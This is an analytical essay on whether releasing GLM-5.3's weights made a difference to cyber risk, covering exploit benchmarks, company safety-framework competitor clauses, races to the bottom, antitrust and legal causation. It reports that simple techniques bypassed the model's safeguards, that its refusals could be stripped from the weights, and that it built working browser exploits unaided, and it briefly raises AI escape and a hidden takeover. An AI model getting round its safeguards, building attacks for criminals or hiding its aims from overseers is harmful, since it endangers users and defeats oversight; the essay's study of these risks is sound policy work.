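Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for having capable open models, but weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3. The company managed with a model that anybody could already download, and only the extra help a new release provides counts in its favor. Z.ai could also provide some of the help it promised without publishing the weights, by scanning maintainers' code on its own computers. Companies with closed models can help defenders whose requests were wrongly refused by checking who they are, as Anthropic began to do for individuals in October.

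The weights add privacy, low cost and the assurance that no company or government can take the model away. A bank that refuses to send its source code to an AI company in Beijing or San Francisco has good reason to value all three.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published its own tests of the model on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test that uses flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Chance alone could easily produce an even larger gap, of ten, between two equally good models.

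Z.ai's own results suggest a wider gap on what seems to be the same test, because Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the stronger Mythos 5 and reported a score that gives partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, also includes other open-weight models.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; DeepSeek V4-Pro (open): 83.3% |
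| Progress towards attacks on a browser component | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; Kimi K3 (open): 32.2% |
| Complete attacks on a browser component | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking control of a program | Anthropic | 4 of 100 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Simulated attacks in several stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

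The last row comes from the security research firm Irregular, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 failed to complete most of the scenarios even once. According to KrASIA, Z.ai also acknowledged limits at the launch, saying the model was better at finding and checking flaws than at exploiting them deeply or running a whole operation.

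Attackers may not need the full model. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months. The gap is longer on an index that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, compiles from several cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3's score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

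GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview by some measures and falls short of it by others. A four-month lag from August puts it level with April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a lag of six or seven months puts it level with January or February, before that model's release.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to stress the danger, since it sells closed models and had just spent months defending its decision to restrict one. But CAISI and Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many companies would have a model comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai published one close to it less than three months later.

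### Could a criminal have used a closed model instead?

By August anyone could pay to use closed models that were better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If those models count as substitutes, Z.ai's release gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they count only if someone with bad intentions can get them to build exploits.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. Because the weights are public, Anthropic could also alter a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, and the copy still performed most ordinary tasks.

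Someone who tricks a closed model is still working where its developer can see. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that criminals care more about privacy than about how brilliant a model is. The criminal economy includes payment systems, markets for attack tools, and brokers who sell access to hacked networks, and he says that no single task limits most of it. An assistant that helps with many of these tasks, and that nobody can watch, could therefore change that economy more than a model that is superb at finding security flaws. Saxe wrote this about GLM-5.2, and it applies more strongly to its successor, GLM-5.3.

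Closed models are still partial substitutes. Anthropic's comparison covered simple techniques, and patient attackers will try others. A criminal who loses one account can sometimes open another.

The fairest baseline for Z.ai is therefore the open-weight models that attackers could already run in private. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored about one point lower than GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, so Z.ai could reasonably say that this ability was already available. Kimi K3 scored 22 points lower at building exploits, so the release added more to this ability, and the argument that others already supplied it is weaker. Defenders also build exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can't do without them.

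In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. He cited a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and took them to believe that such capabilities could no longer be confined to people with good intentions. This was a fair forecast for late August but premature in June, when the best open models were well behind Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 failed every task in Anthropic's test of whether models could take control of programs.

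### A substitute that may be partly a copy

A developer who says "others will have it soon anyway" usually assumes that the others are working independently. Graphistry has suggested, according to Axios, that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. This is unproven, but if it is true, the assumption may not hold for Z.ai.

If the allegation is true, its relevance to GLM-5.3 depends on when the copying happened. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then improve it in a phase called post-training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training. GLM-5.3 would therefore have inherited any copying that went into the base model, but it would have inherited copying from GLM-5.2's post-training only if Z.ai reused that material. Even if GLM-5.3 did inherit some skills from rivals' models, its jump in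 hacking ability could still be the result of Z.ai's own work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Z.ai on its own would have needed twelve months to match a rival's model, and that training on the rival's outputs cut this to five. By selling its model, the rival brought the substitute forward by seven months, so it can't claim that an equal model would have arrived in five months whatever it did. The difference the rival made includes the harm done in those seven months, as well as any harm done through its own service.

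None of this counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Z.ai had little chance to train on that model because, unlike the two that Graphistry named, it wasn't on public sale. The possibility of copying is a bigger problem for a company that sells a strong model and then cites a cheaper imitation of it as proof that restraint is useless.

Developers can try to prevent copying, but honest users may object. According to the Stimson Center, researchers were shocked in June by Anthropic's undisclosed safeguards against distillation, and accused the company of misleading users and hampering open research. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible on 11 June.

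A substitute can also depend on a rival's model without copying it. Competitors learned from Mythos Preview that such a model was possible, and the restriction left many would-be customers without one. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access, and the Chinese security company 360 had already advertised a flaw-finding system in June as the equal of Mythos. If the restriction drew companies into the market, it led to some of the substitutes for Mythos Preview. Selling the model would have removed that incentive but made distillation easier. The first effect would have meant fewer substitutes and the second more, but nobody has measured either.

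### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, writes the newsletter Interconnects. In April, its post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called Mythos a more nuanced case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was real and present, while fears about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical. By the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public sign that much had changed, and Lambert was more confident. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", and that security incidents would clearly have increased, but by accelerating existing trends rather than in a sudden jump.

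That contradicted several well-known commentators. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert pointed out that warnings about open models were predictions that events could refute.

A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, where programmers store and manage code. People called it Black October. Reported hacks also rose. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier claim but admitted to being nervous, and was no longer sure that "fine" was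 the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software.

The name Black October refers to the risks of AI models in general, and it would be a mistake to attribute that month's events to GLM-5.3. The number of disclosures doesn't measure attacks, because it includes serious flaws that defenders found and reported. Anthropic alone had been reporting thousands of flaws. Better closed models, greater effort by defenders, and criminals using older tools could all have contributed. As Lambert noted, the cryptocurrency industry had a long history of thefts before any of these models existed.

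It is also hard to show that GLM-5.3 was not involved. The developer of a closed model can search its records for criminal misuse and publish what it finds, but no developer has records of what criminals do with an open-weight model on their own machines. Reports would therefore undercount attacks with GLM-5.3 even if such attacks were common, so a month without any reports is weak reassurance.

Another difficulty with Lambert's argument is that it treats the weeks after August as a test of what would have happened in April, even though Mozilla and the other Glasswing partners had used the months in between to repair software with Mythos Preview's help. If little happened after attackers could download GLM-5.3 in August, the delay may be part of the reason. Attackers in April would have had easier targets and, if Epoch AI's index is accurate in rating GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview, a better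 tool.

On the other hand, an open Mythos would have reached all the defenders Anthropic left out. Some would have made repairs that nobody made until later, or that nobody has made yet. Lambert thinks open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance, and nothing that happened in the autumn refutes this.

The predictions differ partly because "fine" and "disaster" are such different standards. Lambert accepted that an open release would have led to more break-ins. Society would have coped with them, but to infer that the release would have made no significant difference to the people who had their records or savings stolen is to fall for Glover's size illusion.

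### A thousand dollars and the patch gap

The clearest evidence about GLM-5.3 itself comes from an Epoch AI experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes the repaired code for Firefox before it sends the finished update to users, and the interval between the two is called the patch gap. Skilled attackers have long known that a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this by itself.

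The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, along with some simple tools and the information that was public at the time. Without further help, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. This cost about $1,000 each time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the model succeeded against all six versions tested, which covered every release current between 17 September and 26 October.

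*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report from 2 November, adds that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, but that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. Epoch AI reported its findings to Mozilla, and a version of Firefox released on 27 October fixed a vulnerability that all the attacks had relied on.

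Lambert replied that a working attack is only one step towards doing harm, because a criminal still has to get people to visit the page and then use what it steals. That is true, but criminals already know how to do both, and developing the attack, which used to require a rare expert, now takes two days and $1,000.

The experiment also makes the value of a head start less certain. The earlier calculations counted repairs as a lasting benefit of delay, but each published repair gives attackers a clue they can use until users install the update. A campaign that produces hundreds of repairs therefore gives attackers hundreds of clues. Once a capable open model is available, how quickly repairs reach users matters as much as how many there are. Epoch AI urged developers to shorten the time between publishing a repair and users installing it. Mozilla can do that more easily than a volunteer project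 whose users may not update for months.

### What a publisher answers for

If a criminal uses GLM-5.3 to rob a bank's customers, the criminal, not Z.ai's engineers, chooses the victims and commits the theft. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tracing the cause of a harm tend to stop at the last free and deliberate act. This gives a publisher a real defence. A free society depends on people being able to sell knives, teach chemistry and publish software without being held responsible for everything others do with them.

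Hart and Honoré also recognised that this defence has limits. A decorator who goes out and leaves a client's house unlocked bears some responsibility if a thief walks in, even though the thief acted freely, because keeping thieves out was part of the decorator's duty. The thief's blame does not by itself reduce the decorator's.

A publisher's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of what the model could do, so it can't claim surprise. Accounts differ on how deliberately it created the model's hacking ability. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability developed faster than it expected as it expanded general training. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both could be true, but if Z.ai set out to build the skill, it has less excuse for being unprepared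 for it.

A developer's control over how people use its model also matters. Someone who sells thousands of kitchen knives knows that a few will hurt someone, but can't tell which. A closed developer has more control, because it can watch for signs of misuse and refuse service. An open publisher voluntarily gives up that control. Z.ai said it would keep the most sensitive functions for verified users, which suggests it thought unverified users shouldn't have them. Yet it published weights with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat most of the time, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

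AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, though it wants the risk balanced against the benefits of openness. Irreversibility affects responsibility because an open publisher has to take all its care before the release. If it later learns that criminals are misusing its model, it can only warn people, whereas a closed developer can act and deserves blame if it doesn't.

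Publishing at once can be worse than waiting, even when its expected value is positive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company thinks publishing has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 a month and a 20% chance of doing net harm of 30 a month. The expected value is 8 − 6 = 2 a month, or 48 over two years. Suppose also that three months of testing and limited access would reveal which is the case. If the company waits and publishes only if the results are good, the expected value over the remaining 21 months is 0.8 × 10 × 21 = 168, which is 120 more than publishing at once.

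A substitute can reverse this. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model in three months, the good or harm will come from then on whatever the company learns, so publishing now gains about 6 and waiting gains nothing. This is the best argument for a company in Z.ai's position, and it requires a forecast about other *open* models. In August the nearest ones were well behind at building exploits, and it is uncertain how quickly they would have caught up without GLM-5.3.

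Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait and see with this kind of danger, because criminals who hack people with open models will do billions of dollars of damage in plain view, and governments can react. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it was too late. This argument is a sensible reason not to ban open models based on predictions alone. But GLM-5.3 will remain available, so what governments learn from the damage can only help them decide about the next model.

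CAISI's assessment appeared 23 days after Z.ai published the weights, Anthropic's 35 days after and Epoch AI's in late October. If Z.ai had waited two months and given outside testers access from the start, it could have learned most of what they found before deciding whether to publish. Small security teams could have used the hosted model in the meantime, though they would have had to trust Z.ai with their code. A competitor might also have published first during the delay.

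## Company policies that permit weaker safeguards when a competitor has them

Several AI companies have built the no-difference argument into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. Under these competitor clauses, a company may weaken its safeguards if another developer offers a similar capability with weaker ones.

Anthropic's first clause, in 2023, covered only extreme emergencies, such as somebody developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In such a case the company might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. It adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks but added one in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared.

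By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks used competitors' models as a baseline, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Microsoft and Amazon referred to the idea only briefly, while the other four went further.

| Company, October 2025 | When the clause applied | What the company could do | Conditions or reasons |
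|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | A rival had a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that capability | Not raise overall risk meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
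| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its security levels | Extra security would bring little benefit |
| Meta | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the "critical" threshold | This was part of how Meta defined the threshold |

Anthropic's clause required only that a rival be on track to pass the threshold, so the company could act on a forecast. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the rival had already passed it. Google DeepMind's clause concerned securing model weights against theft. It is the easiest of the four to justify, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

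Meta's definition came closest to the pure no-difference argument, because it counted a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, just as each of Parfit's gunmen could say that the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this definition.

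### How Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, this promise dated from the first version, under which Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

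Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will maintain or strengthen its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make biological or chemical weapons. The new policy drops the old sentence about lowering the required safeguards, so it is firmer in this area. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it can't make more dangerous future models safe. Rivals' behaviour, which used to matter only in an exception, is now the main reason for the policy's design.

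Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when people are most likely to use the no-difference argument. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

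The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use a careless competitor as an excuse. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had criticized most companies for using phrases like "may consider" for decisions such as pausing and for not making clear who had the final say. Anthropic has now named the people who decide, though the policy still leaves them most of their discretion.

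The competitor clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models, and the safeguards on those models, when they review any dangerous model before release. This part of the review may matter as much as the clause. The clause's three conditions don't apply to it, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect a decision without any public announcement.

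OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, uses a pre-AI baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so a rival's weak safeguards don't affect the result.

### What a company has to know about its rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use a competitor clause must establish that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

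Companies find it hard to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can be exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

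A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. Others, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, may not be obvious from the model's answers. Two companies can also achieve equal protection by different methods, so a model that lacks a particular filter may still be well protected.

The judgement about total risk depends partly on what counts as a meaningful increase, which OpenAI's clause does not define. Anthropic's old clause similarly referred to a "small" increase.

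If a company has an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and the judgements are independent, it will get all three right only about 51% of the time (0.8³). Its mistakes will probably favour weaker safeguards, because a company under commercial pressure is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

Open-weight rivals are easier to judge because anyone can download and test their models, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Closed rivals can agree to test one another's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. Without such an agreement, a company knows less about its closed competitors than its open-weight ones, even though the closed ones may be putting it under the most pressure.

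### When a second weak model adds to the danger

Suppose the company is right that its rival's poorly protected model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A second model with equally weak safeguards still adds to the risk of misuse unless attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. These same conditions were in doubt for gpt-oss.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Attackers may use the best-known model, so if a company with a famous product weakens its safeguards to match an obscure rival's, it could help attackers who would never have found the rival. Switching from a closed service to an open-weight model can require powerful computers and some technical skill. Two models may also have different strengths, with one better at planning an experiment, for example,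 and the other at working out why it failed.

Expert attackers are the most likely to know about the competitor's model with weaker safeguards and to be able to switch to it. Novices are the least likely, yet OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is meant to protect against them.

Accidents are different because the people harmed aren't looking for a dangerous model:

**expected accidents = number of users × chance of an accident per user**

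Suppose 100 million people use a company's chatbot, and weaker safeguards raise each user's yearly chance of serious harm, such as encouragement to commit suicide, from one in a million to three in a million. The company then harms 200 more people a year, however many its rival harms. It could reply that strict safeguards would drive users to the rival, but this helps only if its own weakened product is still safer than the rival's. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

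The risk of losing control of AI also grows with the number of models, just as the risk of a leak grows with the number of careless biology laboratories. Two models trained in similar ways might fail for the same reasons. The second would then add less to the chance that at least one escapes human control, but both would be more likely to escape together. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make two of them more than twice as dangerous as one.

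A competitor clause therefore makes some sense for deliberate misuse but very little for accidents or loss of control. Yet OpenAI's clause covers every capability its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement.

### How the weakest developer sets the standard

In this invented example, five companies sell equally capable closed models, and 1,000 people a year try to use one for a serious attack. Strong safeguards stop 99% of attempts and weak ones stop 90%. Of the attackers, 800 look for the least protected model, and the other 200 stay with the one they already use, 40 at each company.

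| Companies with weak safeguards | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest company |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 3.6 |

The first company to weaken its safeguards causes most of the damage. Each of the other four can truthfully say that the 3.6 attacks it adds raise the existing total by about 4%. If all five companies had kept their stronger safeguards until then, 3.6 more attacks would have been an increase of more than a third.

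Together the four followers add only 14.4 attacks a year, but they make the original damage much harder to undo. While only one company has weak safeguards, persuading it to restore them prevents 75.6 attacks a year. Once all five have weak safeguards, persuading that company prevents only 3.6, because the 800 attackers who shop around will go to one of the others. Each company then has a no-difference argument for leaving its safeguards weak.

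Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. It can happen suddenly, when one company's decision releases all the others from their promises, or slowly, through small changes whose combined effect nobody tracks.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival does little to reduce the number of successful attacks. If the rival stops 90% of attempts, OpenAI could keep the promise by stopping 91%. If all four followers did this, there would be 98.4 successful attacks a year instead of 100. Because the promise doesn't specify a margin, OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards to stop only 51% of attempts if the rival's fell to 50%.

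The promise is more useful in other ways. It prevents companies that have made it from undercutting one another, since none of them is allowed to become the weakest. And because OpenAI has promised to *keep* its safeguards stronger than the rival's, it would have to raise them again if the rival improved. If all four followers made the same promise and honoured it, one company's return to strong safeguards would again bring the total down to about 10. This would work only if the companies could see how good one another's safeguards were.

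### The argument for keeping up

Strong safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Safeguards also block legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. In the example above, a company that keeps its strong safeguards after the others have given theirs up prevents 3.6 attacks a year. If those safeguards also stop thousands of security teams from doing their work, they could do more harm than good.

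Williams and colleagues note that safety can bring commercial benefits too. A company with a good safety record may find it easier to attract customers and staff, and it will have less to change when regulation arrives. But these benefits may not cover the costs, especially if customers can't tell which company is safer.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it. On this view, it is better for careful companies to lead.

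Amodei offers some evidence from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

This argument resembles the older chemist's advice to George, but Anthropic's presence doesn't keep a careless rival out and may make the rival hurry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

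The argument also limits how far a careful company can lower its safeguards. Its lead is valuable only because it is more careful than the company that would otherwise lead. If its safeguards stop 91% of attacks and its rival's stop 90%, it hardly matters which company leads.

Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals has some outside support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the other leading companies. But a company may be more careful than its rivals and still be dangerous. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers criticised its decision in February to drop its commitments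 to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

A company can warn about a race while taking part in it without being inconsistent, if it sincerely believes that its participation makes the race safer. But every developer that considers itself more careful than the others can say the same. A promise to stop under stated conditions gives outsiders a way to check that claim, so the criticism of the February decision is harder to answer than the charge of inconsistency.

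Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, its first pause in any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. A company can therefore pause without having promised to, but its rivals can't plan around a pause it can end at any time.

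### Slowing down together

Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If a company with a three-month lead waits six weeks while its rivals do not, it loses about half of that lead. If all the leading American companies wait six weeks, none loses ground to another, and their lead over Chinese developers shrinks by about an eighth to a quarter.

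Whether companies can rely on one another's promises depends on what each would gain by breaking them. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year if both keep strong safeguards and 6 if both weaken them. If only one weakens its safeguards, the other earns 4. If the company that weakens them earns 8, because some customers leave in protest, each does best by keeping strong safeguards as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and good evidence of each other's safeguards may be enough to maintain that trust. If the company that weakens them earns 13, each does better by weakening its safeguards whatever the other does, so breaking a promise needs to carry a penalty of more than 3.

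On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They say a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has also published its record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help establish a common measure of progress. Such a measure would help companies judge how capable a rival's model is, but not how well the rival protects it.

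Companies that agree to slow AI development may break competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

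The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that independently decide to slow down don't break it, even if they do so at the same time, so the subscribers need evidence of an agreement and not just of similar opinions. If there was an agreement, a concern for safety may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. If AI companies agreed to delay their products because racing is dangerous, a court might reject their defence for the same reason. An agreement to use common safety tests would be easier to defend, since each company could still decide what to sell and when.

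Legislation avoids this problem. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments and independent testing, to give outside evaluators access to companies' internal work, and to control the pace of development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports government intervention alongside joint action by laboratories. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that restrict competition, so AI companies can jointly ask for a rule that they might not be allowed to adopt by private agreement. But an American law wouldn't necessarily bind Chinese developers, and American companies could still point to them as a reason to weaken it.

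## How laws treat harm that other sources could also have enabled

A legislature can hold every developer in its territory to the same standard, but it still has to decide whether a developer is excused because another could have enabled the same harm, a problem judges faced long before AI.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman went to hospital after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died. The doctor had been negligent, but the judge in effect accepted a no-difference argument and rejected the widow's claim against the hospital because no treatment could have saved her husband in time.

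The but-for test gives strange results when two wrongs are each enough to cause the harm. It would clear both of Parfit's gunmen, since the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired.

### Merging fires and asbestos dust

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another fire and destroyed Kingston's property. Nobody knew who had started the other fire, and either fire alone would have destroyed the property. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railway liable for the whole loss. Under the but-for test, if two people had negligently set the fires, each could have escaped liability by pointing to the other's fire, and the owner would have recovered nothing.

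The court added that the railway might have escaped liability if lightning had started the other fire, because the owner would then have lost everything even if everybody had behaved properly. In the actual case, he would have lost nothing if both fire-setters had been careful. Not every court makes this distinction. In 1920, Minnesota's supreme court had refused to excuse a railway just because its fire might have joined one that was nobody's fault.

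Mesothelioma is a cancer that usually appears decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres, and many victims had worked for several employers who failed to protect them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), doctors couldn't tell which employer's dust had caused the disease, so no victim could show that he would probably have stayed healthy but for a particular employer's negligence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that it was enough to show that an employer's negligence had materially increased the risk. The judges knew that this might make some employers pay for a disease they hadn't caused, but thought it would be worse to leave the victims without compensation.

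The railway's fire was certainly powerful enough to destroy the property, whereas the dust from any one employer may have done no harm. A victim of an AI-assisted attack could face the same problem as the workers exposed to that dust. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record of which of several models he used. A court might not follow *Fairchild* in such a case, because British judges have been cautious about extending it.

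### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Legal theorists have looked for a single test that covers such cases. Hart and Honoré suggested the main idea, and the American scholar Richard Wright developed it in 1985 as the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. The railway's fire passes because the fire, the dry weather and the wind were enough to destroy the property without the other fire, but the weather and wind alone were not.

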